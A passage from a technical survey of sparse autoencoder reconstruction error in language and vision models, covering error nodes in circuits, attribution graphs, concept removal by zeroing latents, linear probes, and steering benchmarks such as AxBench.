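| The "plural subject" latent at layer 18 | no improvement |
| 25 latents at layer 18 | about 0.6 |
| About 25 latents at layers 18–19 | roughly 0.75–0.85, depending on the variant |
| The top 3 latents at layers 16–21 | about 1 |

(The post describes choosing the top latents from each layer separately, so the total over several layers may be higher than the stated number.)

Restoring the one latent had no effect, so the original hypothesis was wrong. The results fit a weaker version, in which the errors contribute to a group of latents around layers 18 and 19. The recovery was similar when the team also ablated the errors at the word "that", where most of the other influential error nodes are, and also restored attention and MLP latents.

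Kutsyk and colleagues also tested which layers' errors matter most by ablating the errors in blocks of layers, without restoring any. Among four-layer blocks, ablating the errors at layers 14–17 did the most damage, and ablating those in blocks that started at layer 18 or later had very little effect. Among eight-layer blocks, ablating the errors at layers 11–18 did the most damage and reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. These figures may understate the importance of some errors, because other components can compensate for an ablated one, which the team calls self-repair.

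### What the restoration experiment can establish

A successful restoration shows that the damage reaches the output through the restored latents, but it doesn't show what the missing errors contained. Even if the errors carried no information about the subject, and removing them only disrupted the layers that compute its number, setting the number latents back to their correct values would still repair the damage. The evidence gets weaker as the restored latents come from later layers, because late latents may promote a particular verb form almost directly. That may be why three latents from layer 21 are enough.

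A useful control would replace each error with a random vector of the same length and then restore the same latents. If faithfulness recovered equally well, the recovery wouldn't be evidence for cross-layer superposition.

Kutsyk and colleagues list two other explanations, one of which is that the errors may contain ordinary intermediate features that the SAEs failed to learn. They find this odd because the error nodes connect mostly to each other across many layers, so about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss a feature as common as grammatical number. A commenter on the post suggested that SAEs might miss the feature if its intermediate representation is faint and spread over several dimensions, because an SAE would then need several latents for it and would gain little accuracy.

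The team also suggests that the errors contain older, redundant versions of the features, which more prominent versions displaced during training. However, they think ablating the errors has too large an effect for such a side mechanism to explain.

Other results don't fit neatly with any of these explanations. When 25 latents were restored in each of the chosen layers, also ablating the errors at layers 19–23 often raised faithfulness, possibly because those errors depend on activations already damaged upstream and carry the damage forward unless the ablation replaces them. By contrast, no set of restored latents could make up for the loss of the final layer's error.

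To test cross-layer superposition directly, the team tried to train a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but uses one shared set of latents to reconstruct several layers at once. If the errors contain early stages of the number latents, the matching crosscoder latents should have decoder vectors in those earlier layers too, and the lengths of those vectors should rise and fall with the error nodes' attribution scores. But many of the crosscoder's latents never activated, and it didn't reconstruct the activations well enough, so the team hasn't yet been able to run this test.

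They also asked whether the error holds logical combinations of simpler features, such as whether exactly one of "Alice is speaking" and "the sentence contains *not*" is true. For layer 19, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a vector. Probes on the error at first outperformed probes on the full activation, but this advantage disappeared with a better training method. The results are inconclusive, and a probe couldn't show whether the model uses the information anyway. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence about features, because stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behavior.

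### Does the error carry information or keep the activation familiar?

The same commenter raised a rival explanation that doesn't involve hidden features. Downstream layers were trained on real activations, and a reconstruction without its error may be too far out of distribution for them to handle. The layers that normally compute the subject's number would then fail. If so, the error helps the model only by keeping the activation in distribution.

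One of the team members replied that patching the error alone shifts the model towards the other verb form when the error comes from a prompt whose subject has the opposite grammatical number. An error that only kept the activation in distribution shouldn't favor either form. The commenter agreed that this makes the out-of-distribution explanation much weaker, but added that both explanations could be partly true.

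The shift in $m$ alone isn't quite enough to show that the errors carry information about number. On a singular prompt, $m$ starts out negative because the model prefers "is". Any damage that makes the model less certain moves $m$ up towards zero, which looks like a shift towards "are". The gradient estimate is better evidence. If the errors carried no information about number, $e_{\text{patch}} - e_{\text{clean}}$ would have no consistent direction relative to the gradient, and the estimated effects would average out to roughly zero. For the residual-stream errors at the two most important token positions, the estimates were clearly nonzero at several layers and correlated almost perfectly with the full effects of patching. So the errors seem to carry information about number that the model uses.

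The dictionary could still represent that information too. If shrinkage reduces the activation of a "plural" latent, for example, part of the latent's contribution would remain in the error, and patching the error would change the verb. The patching result alone therefore doesn't show that the SAEs lack a feature for number.

There is also some evidence for the out-of-distribution account. With no latents restored, setting the errors to zero did more damage than setting them to their average. The average error is the same on every prompt, so it carries no information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The additional damage must come from losing information common to the whole task, or from an activation further from the model's usual distribution. However, when the team restored latents, faithfulness was higher with zeroed errors than with averaged ones. This surprised the team,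 and neither account predicts it.

Ablating the errors also did more damage than their attribution scores suggested. Ablating the errors in eight consecutive layers hurt the model more than ablating the top ten latents in each of those layers, even where the latents had higher total scores. An attribution score measures the effect of changing the subject's number, so if ablating the errors does more harm than this effect can explain, the errors probably supply something besides the subject's number. Kutsyk and colleagues consider the comparison too noisy to rely on, and they note that a whole error vector and a set of latents are different kinds of object.

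### An experiment to separate the two explanations

The commenter proposed restoring only the linear error or only the nonlinear error, reasoning that recovery from the nonlinear error alone would support the out-of-distribution account. That result would be informative but not decisive, because the nonlinear error also varies from prompt to prompt and so can carry information about the subject. Engels and colleagues also found that the nonlinear error causes a proportional share of the increase in loss.

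A more direct test would separate number from everything else in the error. At each layer, take the average error on plural prompts and on singular prompts, and let $u$ be the unit vector along the difference between them. Each error then splits into a number component and a remainder:

$$e = (u \cdot e)\,u + \big(e - (u \cdot e)\,u\big).$$

An experimenter could replace either part with its average over all prompts and leave the other unchanged. The table gives the faithfulness each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies.

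| Number component | Rest of the error | If the error supplies number | If the error keeps the activation familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 1 | 1 |
| average | original | low | close to 1 |
| original | average | close to 1 | low |
| average | average | 0.13 (measured) | 0.13 (measured) |

Kutsyk and colleagues have results for the first and last rows, and results for the two middle rows would settle the question. Averaging the number component changes only one direction out of 2,304, so it should hardly make the activation less familiar. If it still destroys agreement, the error was supplying information. If faithfulness is well below 1 in both middle rows, both explanations are partly right.

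The experimenter should estimate the direction $u$ on different prompts from those used for testing. The model might also encode number along several directions, so the experimenter should check that a probe can no longer predict number from the edited errors. A change of similar size along a random direction would show how much damage to expect from the size of the edit alone.

Comparing $u$ with the dictionary would show whether the SAEs are missing a direction the model uses. If $u$ is mostly a combination of the decoder vectors of number latents, the SAEs have the right directions but the encoder gets their strengths wrong. Otherwise, the model is using something for which the dictionary has no latent.

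### Error nodes in attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) build a related kind of graph for larger models, using a cross-layer transcoder instead of SAEs. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts the output of an MLP sublayer from the sublayer's input, so it approximates a computation and not just a vector. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The error at a layer is the real MLP output minus the predicted one.

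Replacing every MLP with these predictions gives the replacement model, which has no error terms. On an 18-layer model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder produced the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy prompts by testing only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Attention still runs normally, so the mismatches come only from replacing the MLPs. Errors can compound from layer to layer, as with SAEs run in sequence.

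To explain a particular output, the team builds a local replacement model for one prompt. They add the reconstruction error back as a constant at every layer and position, and they hold the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their original values. These steps guarantee that the replacement matches the original model's activations and outputs exactly on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. The team tests whether they do by changing latents in the original model and comparing the effects with those the graph predicts.

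An attribution graph shows how the latents, the prompt's tokens and the errors combine to give the output. With attention and normalization fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, apart from constants. For an error $e$ and a later latent $t$, the contribution is

$$A_{e \to t} = e^{\top} J\, w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is the latent's encoder vector and $J$ is the linear map that carries the error through the residual stream and the fixed attention to that latent. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes these effects for every error node, on latents and on the output.

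Error nodes in these graphs have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The model computed the missing part of the MLP output from the prompt, but the graphs don't show how. In the graphs of Marks and colleagues, error nodes do have incoming edges, which let Kutsyk and colleagues trace one error to the next.

### Why a share of influence is not an FVU

The replacement score of a graph summarizes how much of the explanation runs through latents. To compute it, one traces influence backwards from the output, dividing each node's influence among its sources in proportion to the absolute sizes of their contributions. All the influence ends at either the prompt's tokens or the error nodes, because neither has incoming edges. The replacement score is the share that ends at the tokens. Kutsyk and colleagues observe that the error nodes' share is often substantial in Anthropic's graphs, especially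 for complex, rare or unusual prompts.

It would be a mistake to read an error share of 40% as meaning that the transcoder leaves 40% of the variance unexplained. The number depends heavily on how many steps the computation takes. Suppose that at every node, errors supply just 5% of the influence, and that the path back to the prompt has ten steps. The share that reaches the tokens is then

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

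so the errors receive 40% in total. A shorter path through equally accurate predictions would give them less.

The direction of the error also matters. If a transcoder predicts $(10, 0)$ for an MLP output of $(10, 1)$, the error contains about 1% of the output's squared length. A later latent with the encoder vector $(0.1, 2)$ receives 1 from the prediction and 2 from the error, so the error contributes two thirds of its input. The error contributes nothing to a latent that reads only the first coordinate, even though the FVU is the same in both cases.

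Contributions also grow in proportion to the error's length, while FVU grows with the square of that length. Taking absolute values can raise the error share further. Two errors that contribute $+5$ and $-4$ to the same latent nearly cancel in the model, but they count as 9 units of influence in the score.

FVU and error share also usually describe different things. FVU for a residual-stream SAE is averaged over ordinary text and covers everything that later layers read at one point in the model, whereas the error share in an attribution graph covers one output on one prompt and includes only errors from the MLPs. A difference in error share is easiest to interpret when two dictionaries of the same type go through the same procedure on the same prompts.

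## Can an edit that keeps the error leave behind what it was meant to remove?

Setting a latent to zero subtracts only the part of the activation that the SAE assigned to that latent. If the reconstruction error also contains part of the latent's concept, an edit that keeps the error leaves that part in place. The concept can also remain in other latents, or be present on a token where its own latent is inactive.

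### What remains after setting a latent to zero

Let latent $i$ have a decoder vector $d_i$ of length one. Setting the latent to zero and keeping the error gives

$$x_{\text{keep}} = x - f_i(x)\,d_i = b + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(x)\,d_j + e.$$

The amount still present along $d_i$ is the dot product of this vector with $d_i$:

$$d_i \cdot x_{\text{keep}} = e \cdot d_i + b \cdot d_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(x)\,(d_j \cdot d_i).$$

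The leftover comes from the error, the SAE's bias, and any active latents whose decoder vectors overlap with $d_i$.

In the earlier worked example, the activation was $(4,3,1)$, the first latent was 3 and the error was $(1,0,1)$. Zeroing the first latent and keeping the error gives $(1,3,1)$, so a quarter of the original amount along $d_1$ remains, all of it from the error. Another way to remove the concept is to ignore the encoder and project out the activation's whole component along the decoder vector:

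$$x_{\text{proj}} = x - (x \cdot d_i)\,d_i .$$

| Edit | Result | Left along $d_1$ | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| Latent set to zero, error kept | (1, 3, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Latent set to zero, spliced | (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Component along $d_1$ projected out | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Shrinkage makes this kind of leftover systematic. The earlier shortfall of $\lambda/2$ for a single decoder vector extends to any active latent, because an ideal encoder sets the derivative of the L1-penalised loss with respect to $f_i$ to zero. This gives $-2\,e \cdot d_i + \lambda = 0$, so

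$$e \cdot d_i = \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

The error therefore contains the same amount of $d_i$ on every token where the latent is active. With $\lambda = 2$ and no overlapping latents, zeroing the latent leaves 1 unit behind, which is 25% of a concept present at strength 4 but 67% of one present at strength 1.5. Without a penalty on strength, the ideal value of $e \cdot d_i$ is zero. Real encoders aren't ideal, so it can still be positive, or negative if the encoder overestimated the latent.

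### Side effects of the three edits

If the concept in the example lies entirely along $d_1$, projection gives the best result because it removes the concept and leaves the unrelated third coordinate alone. If the third coordinate is also part of the concept, only splicing removes that coordinate, and it also removes everything else in the error.

A drawback of projection is that it also changes tokens on which the concept is absent. Suppose another concept has the decoder vector $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and is present at strength 5, giving the activation $(3,4,0)$. Projecting out $d_1$ turns this into $(0,4,0)$ and removes 36% of its squared length. If the encoder correctly keeps the first latent off on this token, zeroing that latent leaves the activation unchanged.

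The damage is small when directions are unrelated, because a random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has only about $1/64$ of its length along any given direction. The damage can be much larger when decoder vectors overlap. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs can learn degenerate mixtures of features when their L0 is too high, and that most SAEs in use have an L0 too low to learn the correct features. If a decoder vector mixes two concepts, both projection and zeroing remove part of the wrong one.

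Projection also removes the bias term $b \cdot d_i$, although it is the same on every token and so says nothing about whether the concept is present. An experimenter can avoid this shift by setting the component to its average instead of zero:

$$x - \big((x - \bar{x}) \cdot d_i\big)\,d_i .$$

### When the concept is present but its latent is off

Zeroing a latent changes the activation only where the latent is active. This limits side effects, but it makes the removal only as reliable as the encoder. If the concept is present but the latent is off, an edit that keeps the error returns the original activation unchanged.

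Feature absorption is a common reason for such gaps. It occurs when one concept implies another, as "the word is *snake*" implies "the word starts with S". A narrow latent for the specific word can then represent the general concept on that word in place of the general latent. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a "starts with S" latent that is active on 95% of the tokens beginning with S and inactive on an arbitrary 5%. Absorption can also be partial, with the general latent weakly active and the narrow one representing the rest of the general concept.

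*A is for Absorption* (2024) reproduces the effect in a toy model where feature 1 occurs only with feature 0. The SAE learned a latent for feature 0 that switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and a latent for feature 1 whose decoder vector combined both features. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the SAE's loss in this setting.

Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors that represent "starts with S" and "snake", and let the activation be $u + v$. Two latents, one for each direction, reconstruct it with a total strength of 2. One latent with the decoder vector $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs it equally well with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The single latent therefore has a smaller L1 penalty, and it also reduces L0 from 2 to 1.

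On this token, clamping the "starts with S" latent to zero has no effect. Splicing doesn't help either, because the reconstruction has no error to drop. In the leftover formula, all the remaining concept comes from the overlap with the "snake" latent, which contributes $\sqrt{2} \times 1/\sqrt{2} = 1$. Zeroing the "snake" latent too would remove $u$, but also the information about which word it was. Projecting out $u$ leaves exactly $v$.

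To find absorption in real SAEs, researchers need a way to detect the concept that doesn't depend on its latent. *SAEBench* uses the first letters of words as its concepts. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the method, which trains a linear probe for each letter and looks for tokens that the probe classifies correctly but the letter's main latents miss. Another latent counts as absorbing the feature if it is active on such a token and contributes strongly along the probe's direction. The same comparison can show where zeroing a latent would fail to remove the concept.

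### A correct decoder vector with an inactive latent

A latent's decoder vector can match a concept almost perfectly even though the latent never responds to the concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this in a toy model that compressed 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations and matched each feature to the decoder vector with the highest absolute cosine similarity. Bal then presented each feature alone in 500 samples and checked whether the matched latent became active.

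With 4 active latents per activation, all 22 features matched a latent with a cosine of at least 0.90, but 2 of the matched latents, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never became active. With 13 active latents per activation, 18 features met that threshold, and 3 of the matched latents never became active.

Bal's abstract gives a much higher rate, up to 77%, for an earlier run with 13 active latents. That is 17 of all 22 matched features, and only one of the 17 had passed the 0.90 threshold. The rate of 3 in 18 is therefore the better estimate for features that look successfully recovered, although it comes from one SAE on one toy model.

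All five inactive matches in the later run had the same cause. The toy model had stored pairs of features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned one latent per line. Because the encoder never outputs negative values, the latent was active for one feature in the pair and never for the second, so zeroing it couldn't remove the second feature. Forcing the latent to a negative value did produce the second feature in the output, and in one case changed it 310 times as much as it changed the other features on average.

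So a successful steering experiment doesn't show that zeroing the same latent would remove the concept. Bal's ablations drop the error, but even if they kept it, zeroing an inactive latent wouldn't remove the concept. Projecting out the decoder vector would remove both members of the pair, including the one the experimenter wanted to keep.

Bal also tried the method on GPT-2 small, using 83 hand-written concepts and estimating each concept's direction from 8 prompts with the concept and 8 without it. Even with the cosine threshold lowered to 0.5, only 7 concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never became active. Seven matches are far too few to estimate how often that happens, since the 95% interval runs from below 1% to about 58%. The ablations also weren't very selective. In the median case, zeroing a latent changed the target concept's output words only 1.6 times as much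 as those of the other concepts.

### Can a task survive on the error alone?

A stricter test removes the whole reconstruction and keeps only the error. If the model can still do the task, no edit to the latents could have removed everything the task needs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) call this a test of necessity in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They applied it to GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary".

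Their intervention replaces the activation with

$$x_{\text{nec}} = \bar{x} + e,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation on the task's prompts. The average preserves what all the prompts have in common, such as their grammar, and removes information about the particular names. If the error contains nothing relevant to the task, the model should do as badly with $\bar{x} + e$ as with $\bar{x}$ alone.

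The metric $m$ is the average difference between the log-probabilities of the correct name and the repeated one, which is about 3.3 in the unedited model. The 2025 version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues defines the score as

$$1 - \frac{\lvert m(\bar{x} + e) - m(\bar{x}) \rvert}{\lvert m(x) - m(\bar{x}) \rvert}.$$

In a made-up example, replacing the activation with its average lowers $m$ from 3.3 to 0.3, and adding the error back raises it to 1.3. The error alone restores a third of the lost performance, so the score is $1 - 1/3 \approx 0.67$.

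The result depended on the SAEs' training data. Removing the SAEs' reconstructions destroyed the task about as thoroughly as mean-ablation when the SAEs were trained on activations from the task's own prompts, but was less effective when they were trained on general web text. Most of the web-text SAEs were also weak by other measures, with only 2 to 12 active latents and 40–90% of the loss recovered relative to mean-ablation. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the task prompts were a much better fit for this task.

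A low score doesn't always mean that the error contains information the model uses for the task. Because the formula uses absolute values, the score also falls if adding the error to the average makes the model do worse than the average alone. This could happen with web-text SAEs, whose average error $\bar{e}$ on the task's prompts may be far from zero. The edited activations would then have an average of $\bar{x} + \bar{e}$ instead of $\bar{x}$. Using $\bar{x} + (e - \bar{e})$ would avoid this shift. The SAEs in this test were trained on the inputs and outputs of individual attention heads, so the results may not carry over to the residual stream.

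Good performance after splicing doesn't guarantee a high necessity score, since the reconstruction and the error can contain the same information. In the worked example, the first coordinate is 4, with 3 units in the reconstruction and 1 in the error. If a later layer needs only half a unit, the behavior survives when the experimenter drops either the error or the reconstruction. A high loss recovered score is therefore weak evidence that a concept can be removed through the latents.

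### Concepts spread over too many latents or none

Makelov and colleagues also tried subtracting only those latents whose activity closely matched a describable property of the prompt, such as a particular name, while leaving the error in place. With the SAEs trained on the task, this often greatly reduced performance. When they tried to swap one name for another, they again edited the original activation, which worked better than editing the reconstruction.

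These swaps were harder with the web-text SAEs, where a noticeable effect often required changing 32 or more latents. But the team could make the swap with a single pair of vectors computed from labelled prompts. The vector for a name was the average activation on prompts with that name, minus the overall average. Subtracting the old name's vector and adding the new one's gave the same prediction as the real activation for the new name in over 80% of cases, excluding one type of edit where the unedited model usually gave that prediction anyway. This method works without an encoder but requires labelled prompts, and the prompts used here all followed a few templates.

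Some concepts had no latent of their own even in SAEs trained on the task. In one attention head, the activation contained both the name that was the correct answer and the name of the repeated person, and removing either changed the output metric by about 0.5. The SAEs had a latent for almost every name as the correct answer, but for at most 22 of the dataset's 216 names as the repeated person, even with 8,192 latents.

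The vectors for the repeated names were only slightly shorter than those for the other names. When the team shrank the other names' vectors, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated names. A small difference in length was apparently enough for the dictionary to omit a concept that the model uses.

The opposite problem occurred with the order of the names, which has only two possible values. The SAEs often split it across ten or more latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning. Zeroing one of these latents would remove the information about order on only a few prompts.

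### Probes on activations, reconstructions and errors

A linear probe can check whether a concept is still readable after an edit. Makelov and colleagues cite a theorem that gives an exact condition: the best linear probe does no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same whether or not the concept is present. Let $\delta$ denote a difference between these two averages. After an experimenter zeroes a set of latents $G$ and keeps the error, the remaining difference in the activation is

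$$\delta x_{\text{keep}} = \sum_{j \notin G} \delta f_j\, d_j + \delta e .$$

Unless this sum is zero, a linear probe can still detect the concept to some extent. Even zeroing every latent in the dictionary would leave $\delta e$.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes to detect harmful intent in user prompts, using either residual stream activations or their SAE reconstructions. They tested the probes on kinds of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that were not in the training data. Probes on the activations were nearly perfect even on these new jailbreaks, while probes on the reconstructions did significantly worse on them.

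The two inputs differ only in the reconstruction error, so the error must contain something that helps the probe. It could be information about harmful intent that the SAE missed, or a correction for distortions that the SAE introduced into the reconstruction. In the second case, a probe trained on the error alone might learn little. Kutsyk and colleagues trained such probes, but their results, described earlier, were inconclusive.

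A probe on a single latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents worked on familiar jailbreaks but did distinctly worse on new ones. Removal would have the same problem, because latents that identify a concept on familiar prompts can fail to identify it on unfamiliar ones, where zeroing them would leave the concept in place.

A probe on the edited latents can't detect anything left in the error, so the deletion could appear successful even when a probe on the full activation would still detect the concept. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) includes a concept-deletion experiment on image models and trains probes on both the models' raw features and SAE latents.

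### Removing a misleading cue from a classifier

Researchers have used latent ablation for harmless kinds of concept removal. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, build on a method by Marks and colleagues that removes misleading cues from a classifier by ablating latents that a person judges irrelevant to its task. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, mention a case where labelled data was scarce and ablating latents worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions. They caution that such successes each come from a single example, and that the comparisons with other methods vary in rigour.

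For a linear classifier that reads the edited activation directly, one can calculate how much of the cue survives. Let $w$ be the classifier's weight vector, and let $\delta$ now compare examples with and without the cue. The cue's average effect on the score is

$$w \cdot \delta x = \sum_{j} \delta f_j\,(w \cdot d_j) + w \cdot \delta e .$$

Zeroing the chosen latents removes only their terms from the sum. Suppose the cue raises the score by 4, with 2.5 coming from the chosen latents, 0.5 from other latents and 1 from the error. Zeroing the chosen latents leaves 1.5 if the edit keeps the error, and 0.5 if it splices in the reconstruction without the error. However, splicing also removes any useful information the classifier was getting from the error. If most of the leftover effect comes from the other latents, zeroing more of them may solve the problem while keeping the error.

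### A readable concept may not be a used one

A probe can detect traces of a concept that are too weak to affect the model. Suppose a later layer responds only when the first coordinate of the activation is above 2. In the worked example, zeroing the latent lowers this coordinate from 4 to 1, so the layer stops responding. But if the coordinate is 0 whenever the concept is absent, a probe can still perfectly distinguish inputs that contain the concept from those that don't.

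A linear probe can also miss a concept that later layers can still use, because those layers aren't linear. Suppose a concept moves a coordinate to $+1$ on half of the prompts that contain it and to $-1$ on the other half, and the coordinate is 0 without it. The average is 0 with or without the concept, and a linear probe on that coordinate fails. A later layer that computes the coordinate's absolute value can still use the concept.

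An experimenter can test whether the model uses what an edit left behind by adapting the test proposed earlier for grammatical number. After the original edit, the experimenter also sets the component along $\delta x_{\text{keep}}$ to its average over all prompts. If the behavior survives the original edit but disappears after this second one, and a random change of the same size doesn't remove it, the model was using what the first edit left behind.

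## Do steering results depend on the error and on how it is handled?

Dropping the reconstruction error can lower accuracy by more than a steering edit raises it, so results depend on how the edit handles the error. But the error doesn't explain the best-known disagreement about SAE steering, because the studies on both sides kept it. Those studies differ mainly in the latents and concepts they used.

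### The same latents under different edits

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, can classify an image by comparing it with a short text for each class and choosing the closest match. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the final-layer activation that summarizes the whole image in CLIP's image encoder. They then amplified all the active latents together on each test image.

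One version multiplied the latents by 1.5 and replaced the original activation with the decoded result. The team also ran this replacement without editing the latents. Their own method adds the change in the reconstruction to the original activation, which preserves the reconstruction error, and then rescales the result to the original length. The table gives accuracy in percent for two versions of the encoder. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet contain general categories, and CUB-200 contains bird species.

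| Images | Encoder | Original | Unedited splice | Amplified, spliced | Amplified, error kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/32 | 61.07 | 58.22 | 62.69 | 64.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 63.96 | 63.42 | 66.81 | 68.08 |
| CUB-200 | ViT-B/32 | 51.76 | 48.08 | 49.41 | 52.69 |
| CUB-200 | ViT-B/16 | 55.06 | 51.43 | 53.28 | 56.14 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 56.64 | 36.33 | 39.49 | 58.14 |
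| Tiny ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 61.08 | 54.84 | 58.81 | 62.92 |

Keeping the error gave the highest accuracy in every row. The spliced edit was more accurate than the original model only on CIFAR-100. In the worst case, dropping the error lowered accuracy by 20 points before any edit, and amplification recovered only 3 of them.

Amplifying the latents raised the spliced model's accuracy by 1.3 to 4.5 points over the unedited splice, which serves as a control. With the error kept, amplification raised the original model's accuracy by 0.9 to 4.1 points. The gain was larger in the spliced model in five of the six rows. Amplification therefore helped under both edits, and the error-preserving edit ended with higher accuracy because it started from an undamaged activation.

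Some of the gain in the spliced condition may come simply from correcting the reconstruction's shrinkage toward the mean. At an FVU of 0.25, an unbiased reconstruction lies about $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$ times as far from the mean as the real activation. Multiplying the latents by 1.5 more than restores the lost distance.

The last two columns also differ in strength. If the error-preserving edit adds $\alpha$ times the latents' total contribution $Wf$, the two results are

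$$x_{\text{keep}} = b + (1 + \alpha)\,Wf + e, \qquad x_{\text{splice}} = b + \gamma\,Wf .$$

They differ by exactly $e$ only if $\gamma = 1 + \alpha$. The best setting that Chatzoudis and colleagues report for CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32 has $\alpha = 1.05$, so the matching splice would use a factor of 2.05, not 1.5. A stronger splice might have narrowed the gap on CIFAR-100, but it is unlikely to have closed the gap of almost 19 points on Tiny ImageNet.

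In the formula, a stronger edit also makes the error matter less, because the error has a weight of 1 and the latents have a weight of $1 + \alpha$. At $\alpha = 1.05$, the error has about half its original weight relative to the latents.

Even when the error is kept, though, an edit can do harm if it is too strong. Applying the error-preserving edit to the last two layers of ViT-B/16 instead of only the last lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 68.08% to 65.72%. Applying it to the last three layers lowered accuracy to 59.36%, below that of the original model. Splicing in unedited reconstructions at every layer gave 64.05%, so the edits caused the harm from steering several layers.

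One ablation in the appendix is hard to classify. The team set the most active latents to zero and described the run as a variant of the amplified splice. If that zeroed every active latent, the splice would output only $b$, which is the same for every image. The model would then put all images in one class and score 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The reported scores are 1.71% and 16.11%, so some image-specific information must have survived, which could have come from the error or from latents that the ablation left active.

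The name-swapping experiments by Makelov and colleagues support the same conclusion for language models, since editing the original activation worked better than editing the reconstruction.

### AxBench

*AxBench* tests whether a method can make a chat model include a given concept in its answers without ruining them. It uses two layers from each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are machine-written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents.

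A language model judges each answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. These are some of the average scores:

| Method | What it does | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | puts an instruction about the concept before the user's request | 0.894 |
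| LoRA | finetunes the model through a small low-rank update to its weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | adds a vector trained to both detect and steer the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | adds the average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 |
| SAE | adds the latent's decoder vector | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | adds the direction that best classifies the concept | 0.098 |

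The last four methods all add a multiple of one vector to the activation, so they all keep the reconstruction error. The comparison is therefore about the quality of the vectors, and the SAE's low score can't come from dropping the error.

The error might still matter indirectly. A difference-in-means vector comes from full activations, so it can include directions that the dictionary lacks, which could explain why it outperformed the SAE. But the linear probe also came from full activations and did worse than the SAE, so access to the content of the error isn't enough to produce a good steering vector.

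Poor reconstruction is also an unlikely explanation. For Gemma 2 2B, *AxBench* applied SAEs trained on the base model to the chat model, which presumably increased their error. The SAEs scored 0.177 and 0.151 on that model, close to their 0.191 and 0.140 on the 9B model. Fixed addition never runs the SAE, so poor reconstruction doesn't affect the edit once the decoder vector is chosen.

The benchmark also tested using labelled data to choose the latent. For each concept, it used the latent that best separated examples with the concept from examples without it. The average score was 0.157, slightly lower than with the latent that Neuronpedia had labelled with the concept, so being good at detecting a concept evidently didn't make a latent good at producing it.

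### Jørgensen and Hansen's response

Jørgensen and Hansen also used labelled data and got much better scores on the same benchmark. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts by topic. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens that activated it and predicted a tag when that share exceeded a threshold. They scored each latent–tag pair with a version of F1, which combines precision and recall, adjusted to make common and rare tags comparable.

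They then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, discarded latents with little estimated influence on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs. For each pair, they clamped the latent to values from 100 to 575 and used cross-validation to choose the strength on some instructions and score the result on others.

With tags from several of the forums, the latents scored about as well as the LoRA result from *AxBench*. Prompting still did better. The error can't account for the improvement, because both studies kept it. Several other things changed:

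| | *AxBench* | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | fixed addition, error kept | clamp, error kept |
| Concepts | machine-written latent descriptions | tags chosen by forum users |
| Latents | one for every concept on the list | the 50 best latent–tag matches |
| Strengths tried | 14 | 20 |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |

The most useful evidence is a control in the second study, where Jørgensen and Hansen evaluated steering with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia labels. The scores were largely consistent with the low SAE scores in *AxBench*, so the change in experimental setup alone didn't produce the gain. When they used Neuronpedia labels for the latents their method had selected, those latents still steered better than random ones, which suggests that better labels explain only part of the improvement.

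The selection also makes the task easier. *AxBench* has to find a latent for every concept on its list, including concepts that no latent represents well. Jørgensen and Hansen search over latents and tags together and keep the best matches, so they don't have to steer towards a tag without a good latent. This may be why labelled data helped them but didn't help the benchmark's own variant. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE has a good latent for any given concept.

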